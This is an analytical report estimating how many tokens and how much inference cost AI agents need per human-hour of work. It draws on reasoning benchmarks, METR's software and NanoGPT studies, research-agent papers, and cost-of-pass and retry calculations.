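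Harder problems need many more tokens. Nous Research excluded the more complex AIME problems because some models would have needed over 30,000 tokens for them. If such a problem takes a good contestant half an hour, the rate is above 1,000 tokens per minute. The same arithmetic applies to graduate-level science questions: a 10,000-token answer to a question that takes a specialist 30 minutes would mean about 330 tokens per minute, but only 110 if the question takes a non-specialist 90 minutes. (These science figures are invented.)

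At the Opus 5.5 output price, the rates in the table correspond to between 3 cents and about $3.70 per human-hour. Most are below GPT-5's calculated rate of 1,700 to 17,000 tokens per minute on software tasks. This must be partly because a software agent has to write code and handle errors as well as reason.

### Efficiency between models

Both models solved the apple problem, so the elevenfold gap in tokens reflects a difference in efficiency, not ability. gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases, used little formatting and checked its result fewer times. Nous Research found that open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. The gap was smaller on mathematics, where even the wordiest models used about three times as many tokens as the efficient closed reference models.

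Newer models still differ in how many tokens they use. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared four families of models on the same 400 questions from eye patients. GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5 used the fewest tokens, and Gemini 3 used the most. The small open model OSS-20b was by far the cheapest, at as little as 3 cents for all 400 answers, but one of its answers used 22,309 tokens.

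Comparisons between models have to use billed tokens, not visible text. Nous Research found about 3 characters of visible text per billed token for open models but only 0.3 for OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's, which return only a summary of their reasoning. Estimating tokens from visible text would therefore make those closed models look about ten times as efficient as they are. The separate reasoning-token counts that some providers supply were also often unreliable.

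### Parallel sampling

Parallel sampling means running a model several times on the same problem and choosing one answer. It adds little elapsed time, but the token count should include every sample. With 25 samples, the apple problem would take 77,600 tokens with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 6,700 with gpt-oss-120b.

If a reliable check can identify a correct answer, and each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k samples is correct with probability

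1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, the chance that at least one of four samples is correct is 87%. Each accepted answer then takes an average of 4 / 0.87 = 4.6 attempts' worth of tokens. Trying one attempt at a time and stopping at the first success would take an average of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 attempts. Parallel sampling is faster, but it nearly doubles the conversion factor compared with sequential attempts.

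When there is no way to check answers, a common method is to sample several and take the most frequent one. This removes random slips but not errors that most samples share. Arthur found that models tended to fail on the same questions as people. On questions that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, only 49% of people's answers were right, about what guessing would achieve. More samples are unlikely to help much on questions like these.

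### Known answers

All of these problems contain the information needed to solve them, and the researchers knew the answers in advance. A scientist often has to find the data first and may not know whether the question has an answer, as with open mathematical problems. Nous Research included one puzzle with no solution, a version of a riddle about four people crossing a bridge with one torch. The models produced longer traces for it than for any other logic puzzle, because they tended to try many approaches before giving up.

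Training also favours closed problems, because a program can check a mathematical answer and developers can reward models for correct solutions and then for short ones. Research tasks offer fewer such checks, so models may have had less practice at doing them efficiently. The human solving times are also short, with an hour being about 260 times as long as a typical question in Arthur's study. If tokens rise with human time as they do for model C, extrapolating to an hour at a constant rate would overestimate the tokens by a factor of 16.

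## Measured token use on machine-learning research tasks

Machine-learning research is well suited to measuring a conversion factor between tokens and human time for work that takes hours or weeks. An agent can do nearly all of the work on a computer, and a score usually shows whether a new result beats the last one. But few records include all the data needed to calculate the factor, and human time is most often missing.

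### Eight hours on RE-Bench

METR gave human experts and AI agents eight hours each on RE-Bench, its 2024 set of seven machine-learning research problems. Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* quotes METR's averages. An agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 per run, at a cost of about $123. METR paid its human experts about $1,855 on average, so the agent cost 6.6% as much.

Dividing the agent's figures by eight gives 62,000 output tokens, 3.6 million input tokens and $15 per hour, but these are runtime hours. Giving both sides the same time doesn't mean that they do the same amount of work. An agent may stop making progress after an hour and keep writing, or spend most of the day waiting for a training run. The human-hours of its run are the hours that people would need to reach the same score. Suppose that people average a score of 0.2 after two hours, 0.5 after eight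 and 0.7 after twenty (invented figures):

| Agent's score after eight hours | Human time for that score | Output tokens per human-hour | Cost per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 hours | 250,000 | $62 |
| 0.5 | 8 hours | 62,000 | $15 |
| 0.7 | 20 hours | 25,000 | $6 |

Estimates of tokens per human-hour from the same run differ tenfold depending on how well the agent did. If it never improved on the starting code, it completed no human-hours of work.

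The 6.6% also depends on the experts' pay and on caching. METR's experts earned about $232 an hour. At $143.61 an hour, the rate METR used for a Google engineer in its time-horizon study, eight hours of work would cost $1,149, and the agent's cost would be 11% of that. METR noted that better caching could have made the runs much cheaper. At Opus 5.5 prices, the same tokens would cost $126 without caching and $21 if the cache supplied 95% of the input.

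### Software tasks with known human times

METR's time-horizon study is a better source for a conversion factor because it gives a human completion time for each task. In another passage that Milkweed quotes, Kwa and colleagues found that over 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have cost for the same task. Most successes therefore cost under $14.36 per human-hour. Including the failed runs would roughly double that figure at a success rate of 50%.

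Milkweed estimates from the data that $80 of tokens did about 13 hours of human work, or $6 an hour. Because $6 was about half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, he equates an hour of human work with half an H100-hour, and concludes that the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2024 could match 8 million people. But at the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, $6 pays for three chip-hours, and the same chips would match only 1.3 million people. Neither count is reliable, because the $6 is a price for tokens, and nobody outside the companies knows how much chip time it pays for.

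Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a human an hour, is still the most useful figure of this kind, though the range is wide. Newer models may need fewer tokens per accepted result if they succeed more often, but time horizons alone can't show this. METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, at 162 minutes, compared with its original figure of 137 minutes for GPT-5. The uncertainty range for the newer model, 75 to 350 minutes, includes the older model's horizon.

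### Fifty experiments for $200

Most reports on research agents in 2026 give token counts but not how long the same work would take a person. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Morgan Stanley that runs a campaign of experiments from a dataset and a stated goal. It explores the data, writes and checks its own evaluation program, and runs up to 50 experiments on four H100 chips. One agent proposes the experiments, and others write the code and analyse the results. They share a file of lessons, which the system adds to every later prompt.

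In one task, the system had to find the best small language model that it could train in 20 minutes. In another, it forecast traffic on roads around San Francisco. Lower scores are better in both:

| Task | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Token cost | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | GPT-5.2 | 84 million | 1.0 million | $150 | 0.970 |
| Small language model | Claude Opus 4.6 | 117 million | 1.5 million | $200 | 0.758 |
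| Small language model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 195 million | 3.4 million | $120 | 0.869 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 74 million | 1.4 million | $180 | 0.0220 |
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 million | 1.7 million | $200 | 0.0214 |

The experiments themselves add $100 to $600 in chip time, so the tokens may be less than half of the bill.

Without a measured human time, the conversion to human-hours depends on an assumption. If a researcher would spend an hour coding and analysing each experiment, 50 experiments are 50 human-hours, and the campaign costs $2.40 to $4 per human-hour. But a specialist might reach the same score with a day of well-chosen experiments, in which case a $200 campaign amounts to eight human-hours of work at $25 each. Counting experiments also gives the agents credit for their poor choices. Opus spent 14 of its 50 traffic experiments on corrections to the forecasts, none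 of which helped much, and these count as human work only if a person would have tried them too.

Failed experiments within a campaign raise the cost of each valid one. In the language-model task, 17 of GPT-5.2's 45 experiments produced no valid measurement, compared with one of Opus's 37. GPT-5.2's campaign was $50 cheaper, but both campaigns cost about $5.50 per valid experiment. Opus's experiments also led to a much better trained model, which the number of valid experiments doesn't reflect.

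Hogan and colleagues' dollar figures are inconsistent. They priced the main campaign, which used 84 million input tokens, at $150. They repeated the experimental phase with GPT-5.2, using 74 to 97 million input tokens per run, and priced each repeat at $50 to $70. They take the repeats as confirmation that the experimental phase accounts for nearly all of the cost, but the repeats cost less than half as much as the main campaign. Different caching assumptions could explain the gap. Until someone explains it, the token counts are safer to use than the prices.

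Much cheaper methods sometimes did surprisingly well. On the traffic task, a single call to GPT-5.2 that cost under $1 scored 0.0269, better than the 0.0278 from a simple loop of 50 proposals that cost about $50, though the full campaign clearly beat both. On the language-model task, the loop scored 1.020 and five runs of the full system scored between 0.964 and 1.020, so the worst run only matched the loop. Because results vary this much between runs, a single campaign is weak evidence of what $150 of tokens can achieve.

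### The same task with different methods

Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, gave several research agents the same tasks and the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so differences in token use come mainly from the harness. Their harness, AIM, sorts ideas into groups, ranks them, and checks that the code tests the intended idea. One task, Flash Attention, is to speed up a C program that computes a model's attention step. Each agent could test up to 300 versions within six hours.

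The table gives averages over three runs. The costs assume Opus 5.5 prices for every harness because Choi and colleagues report tokens rather than dollars.

| Harness | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Score | Cost without caching | Cost with 95% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1,740 | 90.1 million | 2.25 million | 90.5 | $405 | $80 |
| ScientistOne | 1,550 | 70.3 million | 1.77 million | 86.2 | $317 | $63 |
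| AIRA (tree search) | 121 | 0.9 million | 3.17 million | 77.9 | $67 | $64 |
| Arbor | 432 | 14.4 million | 0.29 million | 77.2 | $63 | $11 |
| AIRA (evolutionary) | 83 | 0.5 million | 2.20 million | 76.3 | $46 | $44 |

Arbor and the two versions of AIRA reached almost the same score, so a person would need about the same time to match any of them. Their conversion factors can therefore be compared without knowing how long that is. AIRA's tree search used 11 times as many output tokens as Arbor, and Arbor used 29 times as many input tokens as AIRA's evolutionary version, so their ranking by tokens depends on which tokens are counted. AIRA's evolutionary version is the cheapest in dollars without caching, but Arbor is the cheapest with caching.

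The harnesses differ in how much they read and write per call. AIRA wrote about 26,000 tokens per call, including its reasoning, and read fewer than 8,000, while AIM read about 52,000 and wrote 1,300. Across the harnesses and all ten tasks, average output tokens per run varied 25-fold and average input tokens almost 4,000-fold.

Systems that used far more tokens sometimes scored no higher. On a task of choosing training data for a small model, ScientistOne read 1.5 billion tokens and scored 45, while Arbor read 9 million and scored 47 (with a wide margin of error). At Opus 5.5 prices, ScientistOne's input alone would cost about $6,100 without caching and $590 with 95% cached. On a task of programming a graphics chip to match sets of 3D points, AIRA's tree search scored 54.5 after reading 0.9 million tokens, and AIM scored 53.5 after reading 372 million.

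Total token counts can also be misleading because each agent kept working after reaching a good result. AIM often used more tokens than ScientistOne in total, but on nine of the ten tasks it needed fewer to reach ScientistOne's best score, and up to 3.4 times fewer on the data task. A measure of the tokens needed for a particular result should therefore include only those used up to the point when the agent reaches it. This requires the harness to record the token count alongside each score, and the agent or its user to recognise that the result is good enough.

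### Ten weeks on one design problem

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent work for about ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition network. The network had to compare channels (the different features computed from an image) instead of places in the image. The agent tried about 100 changes, one at a time, and kept only those that improved accuracy. The training runs took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

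Safdar and Saadeldin didn't log token use, but they estimate roughly from their budget that the agent used tens of millions of tokens. If the total was 30 million, the agent used about 300,000 tokens per change, compared with 1.5 to 4 million per experiment in the AlphaLab campaigns. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent stopped after submitting each job and a script restarted it when the job finished, so it used no tokens while waiting. Queueing and training took about 90% of the ten weeks. Many of the changes were also small, such as a different learning rate.

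Tokens were probably the smallest cost:

| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30 million at Opus 5.5 prices | $18 to $600 |
| Chips | 2,400 hours at $2 | $4,800 |
| Human oversight | 50 to 100 hours at $75 | $3,750 to $7,500 |

The low token cost assumes that 1% of the tokens were output and that 95% of the input came from the cache, while the high one assumes that all the tokens were output. The oversight row assumes five-day weeks and the one to two hours a day that Safdar and Saadeldin report for active phases. They also changed the agent's instructions, gave it access to research papers and suggested directions for the final phase.

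This oversight reduces the labour that the agent saved. If each change would have taken a researcher two hours, all of them would have taken 200 hours, and the agent saved 125 after subtracting the 75 hours of oversight. If each would have taken 45 minutes, the agent saved no researcher time. Safdar and Saadeldin don't claim that the agent was cheaper than a researcher.

Progress was also very uneven. The first change raised accuracy on a small set of images from 70% to 91%, about four-fifths of the total gain on that set. At the end of the project, 18 attempts on the much larger ImageNet set raised accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. A researcher might have spent about as long on each of those attempts as on the first change. Tokens per human-hour could therefore stay constant while tokens per unit of progress rose greatly.

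### What OpenAI's research staff spend

Data from a working laboratory can show how people use agents in practice, which benchmarks can miss. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the median member of its research organisation used over $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, and that the member at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. It also reported 3.1 agent-workdays of runtime per human workday.

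It is tempting to divide $600 by 3.1 and conclude that a day of AI research labour costs $194, or $24 an hour. This fails even as a price for runtime, because $600 is what the person in the middle spends and 3.1 is a ratio of totals. The total depends heavily on the biggest users. If the top tenth of staff spend at least $7,000 each and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least:

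0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

Dividing this by 3.1 gives at least $303 per agent-workday, or $38 per hour of runtime. The true figure may be several times higher because some people in the top tenth may spend far more than $7,000.

Even a correct price for agent runtime wouldn't give the price of research, because runtime doesn't measure work done. It may include time spent watching a training run, which a person would check only occasionally. OpenAI found that use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown markedly since January, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output. Any factor derived from these data would therefore apply mostly to coding, troubleshooting and monitoring. OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers.

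Spending has risen too fast to be a measure of labour. According to Tunguz, an investor who blogs about technology, the median was $14 a day in late March, so it rose more than 40-fold in under five months. It rose because people gave the agents more work, ran more of them at once, and perhaps became less careful about small tasks, not because an hour of research became 40 times as expensive.

Converting the $600 into tokens gives only a rough, wide estimate of how much work it buys. With the mix of tokens that Zhu and colleagues recorded, and using Opus 5.5 prices in place of OpenAI's, $600 buys about 4.8 million output tokens and 1.4 billion input tokens. At GPT-5's rate of 100,000 to a million tokens per hour-long software task, those output tokens correspond to between 5 and 48 hours of human work a day, so the median researcher's agents could be doing less than one person's work or as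 much as six people's.

The $600 also excludes human attention, although over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Heavy users can't watch their agents closely. OpenAI reported in June that the top 1% of Codex users on its staff regularly ran over 60 hours of agent work a day. A person who spent eight hours a day only supervising that work could give each agent hour at most eight minutes of attention.

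OpenAI may already have most of the data needed for a valid estimate. It uses a model to estimate how long each request would take a human and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Dividing the total inference bill for a period by the estimated human-hours of that period's successful tasks would give a cost per human-hour that includes spending on failures. The remaining weaknesses would be the model's time estimates and the tasks with uncertain outcomes, which OpenAI leaves out of its success rates.

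### What each hour means

The hourly costs from these cases look more comparable than they are:

| Case | What the hour is | Output tokens per hour | Inference cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench agents | Runtime, at any score | 62,000 | $15 |
| METR's software tasks | Human-hour, successful runs only | Not given | Under $14 for over 80% of runs |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | Human-hour | 100,000 to 1 million | $1 to $10 |
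| AlphaLab campaigns | One experiment, assumed to take a person an hour | 20,000 to 68,000 | $2.40 to $4 |
| OpenAI's research staff | Runtime, whatever the outcome | Not given | At least $38 |

Only the two rows on software tasks use human times that don't depend on the AI's run, and those tasks are shorter and better defined than most research. For machine-learning research, the evidence supports a price per run or per experiment, but not yet per human-hour. A forecaster who needs an hourly price could start from GPT-5's range and add chip time and supervision separately, because each probably cost several times as much as the tokens in the ten-week project.

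## Charging for failed runs and diminishing returns

A result costs more than the run that produced it, because the buyer also pays for failed runs, for someone to check the output, and for finishing any work the agent leaves undone. These costs tend to grow as tasks get longer, so a conversion factor measured on easy tasks is too low for hard ones.

### Cost-of-pass

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure of that name, which is the expected cost of one correct answer to a given problem. It equals the cost per attempt divided by the probability of success. They ran ten models eight times on each problem from the 2024 AIME, the American school mathematics contest, and estimated that a human expert would cost $20 a problem (12 minutes at $100 an hour). The last column of the table gives the average cost of a correct answer when each problem goes to the model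 or the expert, whichever is cheaper.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Accuracy | Average cost / average accuracy | Cost with an expert as backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.00056 | 14.6% | $0.004 | $14.67 |
| o3-mini | $0.02 | 77.1% | $0.03 | $2.03 |
| o1 | $0.52 | 72.5% | $0.72 | $2.85 |

GPT-4o mini got most of the problems wrong in all eight attempts, so its estimated cost-of-pass on them is infinite and the expert has to solve them. Dividing average cost by average accuracy hides this and makes the model look like the best buy by far. The $14.67 figure implies that the expert handled 22 of the 30 problems, compared with three for o3-mini. A full set of correct answers therefore costs a seventh as much with o3-mini, even though each attempt costs over 30 times as much.

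At o3-mini's output price, 2 cents buys about 4,500 tokens, so the model used roughly 30,000 output tokens, or 13 cents, per human-hour of accepted answers. Adding the expert's fees for the other three problems brings the cost of the whole set to about $10 per human-hour.

Erol and colleagues' calculation assumes that the buyer already knows which problems the model can't solve. Finding out costs almost nothing at 2 cents per attempt, but it could be one of the largest items in the budget for research agents that cost hundreds of dollars per run.

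### Retrying hard tasks

Cost-of-pass also assumes that attempts are independent. This may be roughly true of repeated attempts at one problem, but it is badly wrong when one average success rate is used for a batch of different tasks, because a failure is evidence that the task is hard.

*The Retry Tax* (2026) gives the example of a batch in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance. The average is 50%, which suggests two attempts per completed task. But after one failure, the task is probably from the hard half, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is only 18%. The results for three retry policies are:

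| Policy | Attempts per task | Tasks completed | Attempts per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Up to four attempts | 2.3 | 67% | 3.4 |
| Retry until it succeeds | 5.6 | 100% | 5.6 |

Raising the limit from one attempt to four completes another 17% of the tasks, and each of these extra completions takes 7.4 attempts on average. At $4 an attempt, the average cost of a completed task rises from $8 to about $14, but each extra completion costs about $30. The $30 is the relevant cost when deciding whether to allow more retries.

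Real batches can be worse than this, because the model has no chance of completing some tasks. For example, GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon.

Failed runs may also use more tokens than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which tested several harnesses and models on one software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. If half the runs fail, each completed task uses about 263,000 input tokens. Dividing the successful run's tokens by the success rate would give only 163,000. The paper calculates its main cost figures from completed runs alone, because it treats a failed run as having no cost per result, and reports the cost of failure separately. That is clear for a benchmark, but a conversion factor needs to include the tokens from both failed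 and completed runs.

### Recognising a success

Retrying until an attempt succeeds works only if someone or something can recognise success. Checks in research are rarely perfect. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, and the check accepts correct results with probability u and wrong ones with probability v. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out the general case, which for a single check reduces to:

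s = p × u + (1 − p) × v

attempts per accepted result = 1 / s

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p) × v / s

If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the check accepts 90% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones, the agent needs an average of 3.8 attempts per accepted result, and 31% of accepted results are wrong. With a perfect check, it would need five attempts. Accepting wrong results therefore makes AI work appear to need less compute, because it counts some failed attempts as successes.

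Requiring a result to pass the check twice reduces the share of accepted results that are wrong to 5% and raises the number of attempts needed to 5.9, provided that the check's errors are independent. They often won't be, because a reviewer who accepts a flawed analysis because it is plausible will probably accept it again.

More retries also make the accepted results less reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this in coding tasks, where programs can pass the tests and still contain bugs. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When the paper penalized these errors, additional attempts soon brought little benefit and eventually did harm. If the check above is applied to the batch from *The Retry Tax*, 10% of the results accepted on the first attempt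 are wrong, compared with 48% of those accepted on the fourth.

Without a way to check answers, choosing the most common one can fail because the correct answer is too rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each problem and found that this was true of many mathematics problems. Voting can also improve accuracy too little to justify the cost of the extra answers. Erol and colleagues found that taking a vote among three or four answers didn't reduce the cost of a correct answer on any of their six sets of problems.

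Cost-of-pass depends heavily on how answers are checked. In an extreme case, Erol and colleagues had a small model guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. This cost $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for o1 with an expert as backup. The guesses are worthless to a scientist, who can't tell which quarter of them are right. Erol and colleagues suggest requiring several successes in a row, which would make guessing very expensive.

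### Paying for review and rework

When no automatic check exists, a person has to review the result and may have to redo the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated the time and cost of both for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. An experienced professional took an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

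Let M be the cost of a model's attempt, R the cost of reviewing it, H the cost of doing the task by hand, and w the model's win rate, which is how often graders preferred its work to a professional's. If the professional tries the model once and does the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected cost is:

M + R + (1 − w) × H

If the professional keeps trying until a result is good enough, the cost is:

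(M + R) / w

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, and each attempt cost about 76 cents. One try therefore costs $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307, which is only slightly less than $361. The table shows how many times cheaper than a professional each approach was:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Price of an attempt only | 5,172 | 474 |
| One try, then do it by hand | 0.90 | 1.18 |
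| Try until it is good enough | 0.53 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o cost about a tenth as much per attempt as the other model, but using it still cost more than working without it. At these prices, an attempt is worthwhile only if w × H exceeds M + R, which requires a win rate (w) above 24%.

For GPT-5 with repeated tries, each accepted result costs $1.95 in inference and about $220 in review. The average task takes a human 6.7 hours, so the total cost is $33 per human-hour, of which 29 cents is inference. Halving the review time would save $16 per human-hour, compared with 15 cents from halving the number of tokens.

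The figure of 1.63 is probably too favourable in one respect, because it matches a calculation that applies the average win rate to every task, when hard tasks would need far more tries. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that it errs in the other direction, because a professional who retries would correct the prompt and review the next version faster, which should improve both w and R.

The required quality matters more than either. Graders later reexamined the GPT-5 results that had lost to a professional's and rated 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Most of the others were acceptable but weaker. If "acceptable" is the standard, GPT-5 passes about 82% of the time, and trying it once makes the work 2.4 times cheaper instead of 1.18 times. However, about 3% of the losing results were catastrophic, and the formulas don't include damage from mistakes that the review misses. Research would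 often need more review relative to the work than these office tasks do, because checking a surprising result can mean repeating the experiment.

### Hourly cost along a model's curve

Spending more on each attempt is an alternative to making more attempts. An agent with a larger token budget can complete longer tasks, but the return on each extra dollar eventually falls. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a chart from METR to estimate how quickly the return falls. The chart plots several models' 50% time horizons against the money spent per task.

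Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task by the time it takes a human. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines are further to the left. For each model, Ord found the point where one of these lines just touches the model's curve. This point, which he calls the sweet spot, is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Doubling the budget more than doubles the length of task the agent can complete before the sweet spot, and less than doubles it afterwards.

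| Model | Point on the curve | Cost per human-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |

The human engineers on METR's chart cost at least $120 an hour. GPT-5's figures put a 45-minute task at about $10 and a two-hour task at $240, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. These are prices per attempt, and only half of attempts succeed. Even if retries were independent, an accepted result would cost twice as much, which is $26 per human-hour for the shorter task and $240 per human-hour for the longer one.

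Earlier evidence from METR suggested much lower costs. Most of the successful runs that Kwa and colleagues analysed cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would be paid for the same work. This is probably compatible with Ord's higher figures, because most successes are on tasks well within a model's ability, while Ord's figures are for tasks at the limit of that ability.

Ord doubts the prices because METR's costs for the OpenAI models seem to have been estimated from an older model, o1, and the true costs may be several times lower. He therefore advises against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as people. Some curves also rise suddenly at the end because the agent delayed its answer until its budget had almost run out, which makes it hard to tell where the plateau begins. But an error in the price per token would move a model's whole curve sideways without changing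 its shape, so GPT-5's ninefold increase between 45 minutes and two hours would remain even if both prices were five times too high.

### Cost relative to human cost

Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per task and per human-hour. He concluded that spending on inference may be driving part of the growth in time horizons, and that the best measured performance may increasingly be too expensive to use in practice.

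Part of the rise in cost needs no such explanation. A four-hour task costs four times as much as a one-hour task when a person does it, so an agent that takes on longer tasks should be expected to use more tokens. What would be worrying is a rise in the agent's cost as a share of the human cost. Three invented models, with people paid $100 an hour, show the difference:

| Model | Task length | Agent's cost | Human cost | Agent's share of human cost |
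|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 1 hour | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| New model A | 4 hours | $20 | $400 | 5% |
| New model B | 4 hours | $200 | $400 | 50% |

Both new models cost more to run than last year's. Model A's developers could repeat their improvement many times without AI work becoming more expensive than human work, but repeating Model B's even once would raise the agent's cost another tenfold, from 50% to 500% of the human cost.

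This reply weakens Ord's argument from total cost, but his argument from hourly cost already allows for task length. The evidence for that second argument is weaker. It depends on a weak correlation across a handful of models, the uncertain OpenAI prices affect several of the most expensive points, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date. A similar METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars also shows that models with longer horizons tend to use more, though the gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller. The evidence that hourly cost rises steeply as one model approaches its limit is much stronger than the evidence that it rises from one generation to the next.

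### Break-even on NanoGPT

The best evidence on diminishing returns in research comes from *Expenditure Horizon*, which METR published in July 2026. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. Agents have tended to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so it is cheaper to pay people when the budget is above the horizon.

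METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate how much human work progress took, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on changes that made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion for each record and estimate the work involved. It estimated 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low, and correcting for this raised the figure to 16 hours. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

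These hours include many dead ends. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 of 25 hours on ideas that failed. But the hours leave out other work, such as work on the research papers that inspired some of the changes. They also leave out the around 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours per record from the interviews. METR left out spending on chips too, but each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000, over 25 records in total, which is less than a tenth of the value of their time.

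METR started six models from the 78th record, set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 H100 chips. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, but expects cheaper experiments to change the horizon only modestly.

Training times vary by chance, and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster but aren't. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 second at $2,300. Their final versions were about 1.5% and 1% faster than the starting point, respectively.

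The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes from these two models and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to add to the project, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data. He rejected a change that froze part of the network once training was very close to the target, because it was tuned too closely to that target. Most of the other ideas were small adjustments to settings.

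The horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human figure raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The agent's curve is nearly flat after its early gains, so a small change in the slope of the human line moves the crossing point a long way.

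By the same figures, Opus 4.8 had gained about 0.12% after spending $120 and 1.32% after $3,300. The $14,400 is more than a run could spend, so METR must have extended the curve at its final level, which works out at 1.44%. Up to $6,700 of further spending therefore bought only another 0.12%, equivalent to about two human-hours, at up to $3,500 an hour.

Running the agent again from the start might not have found more. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run would mostly find the same ones. If so, retries on an open-ended problem are correlated even when every attempt makes some progress.

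METR's starting point may also have made the agents look worse, because earlier AI systems had already contributed to it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the study didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were all out by the time The Decoder covered the results. The horizons are therefore out of date, and they also don't measure what a researcher and an agent could achieve together.

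### Tokens at the break-even point

At the expenditure horizon, the agent by definition costs as much as a person, here $150 per human-hour. If experiments are 70% to 90% of the agent's cost, the chips cost $105 to $135 per human-hour and the tokens $15 to $45. At Opus 5.5 prices and with the token mix that Zhu and colleagues recorded, $15 to $45 buys 120,000 to 360,000 output tokens and 35 to 105 million input tokens. The output range lies within Epoch AI's range of 100,000 to a million tokens for GPT-5 on hour-long software tasks, but the agreement is rough because token prices were different for METR's agents, which may also have used a different mix.

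Counting only the changes that the maintainer would accept raises the cost. At Opus 4.8's horizon, the token cost rises to $25 to $75 per human-hour if 60% of the gain is acceptable, and at GPT-5.5's horizon it rises to $30 to $90 if half is. The agent was cheaper per human-hour at smaller budgets. After spending $120, Opus 4.8 had matched about two human-hours at a total cost of $60 each, of which $6 to $18 went to tokens if the share spent on experiments was the same.

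### Which point to report

In its note on capability measures, METR compares the human curve of score against spending with a similar curve for the agent. Most of the measures in this field are different ways of reading those curves:

| Measure | What it reads from the curves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark score | The agent's score at a fixed budget |
| Cost-of-pass | The agent's cost of reaching a fixed standard |
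| Time horizon | The human time needed to match the agent's score |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person |
| Expenditure saving | The most money that using the agent first can save |
| Human-relative cost | The human cost divided by the agent's cost for the same score |

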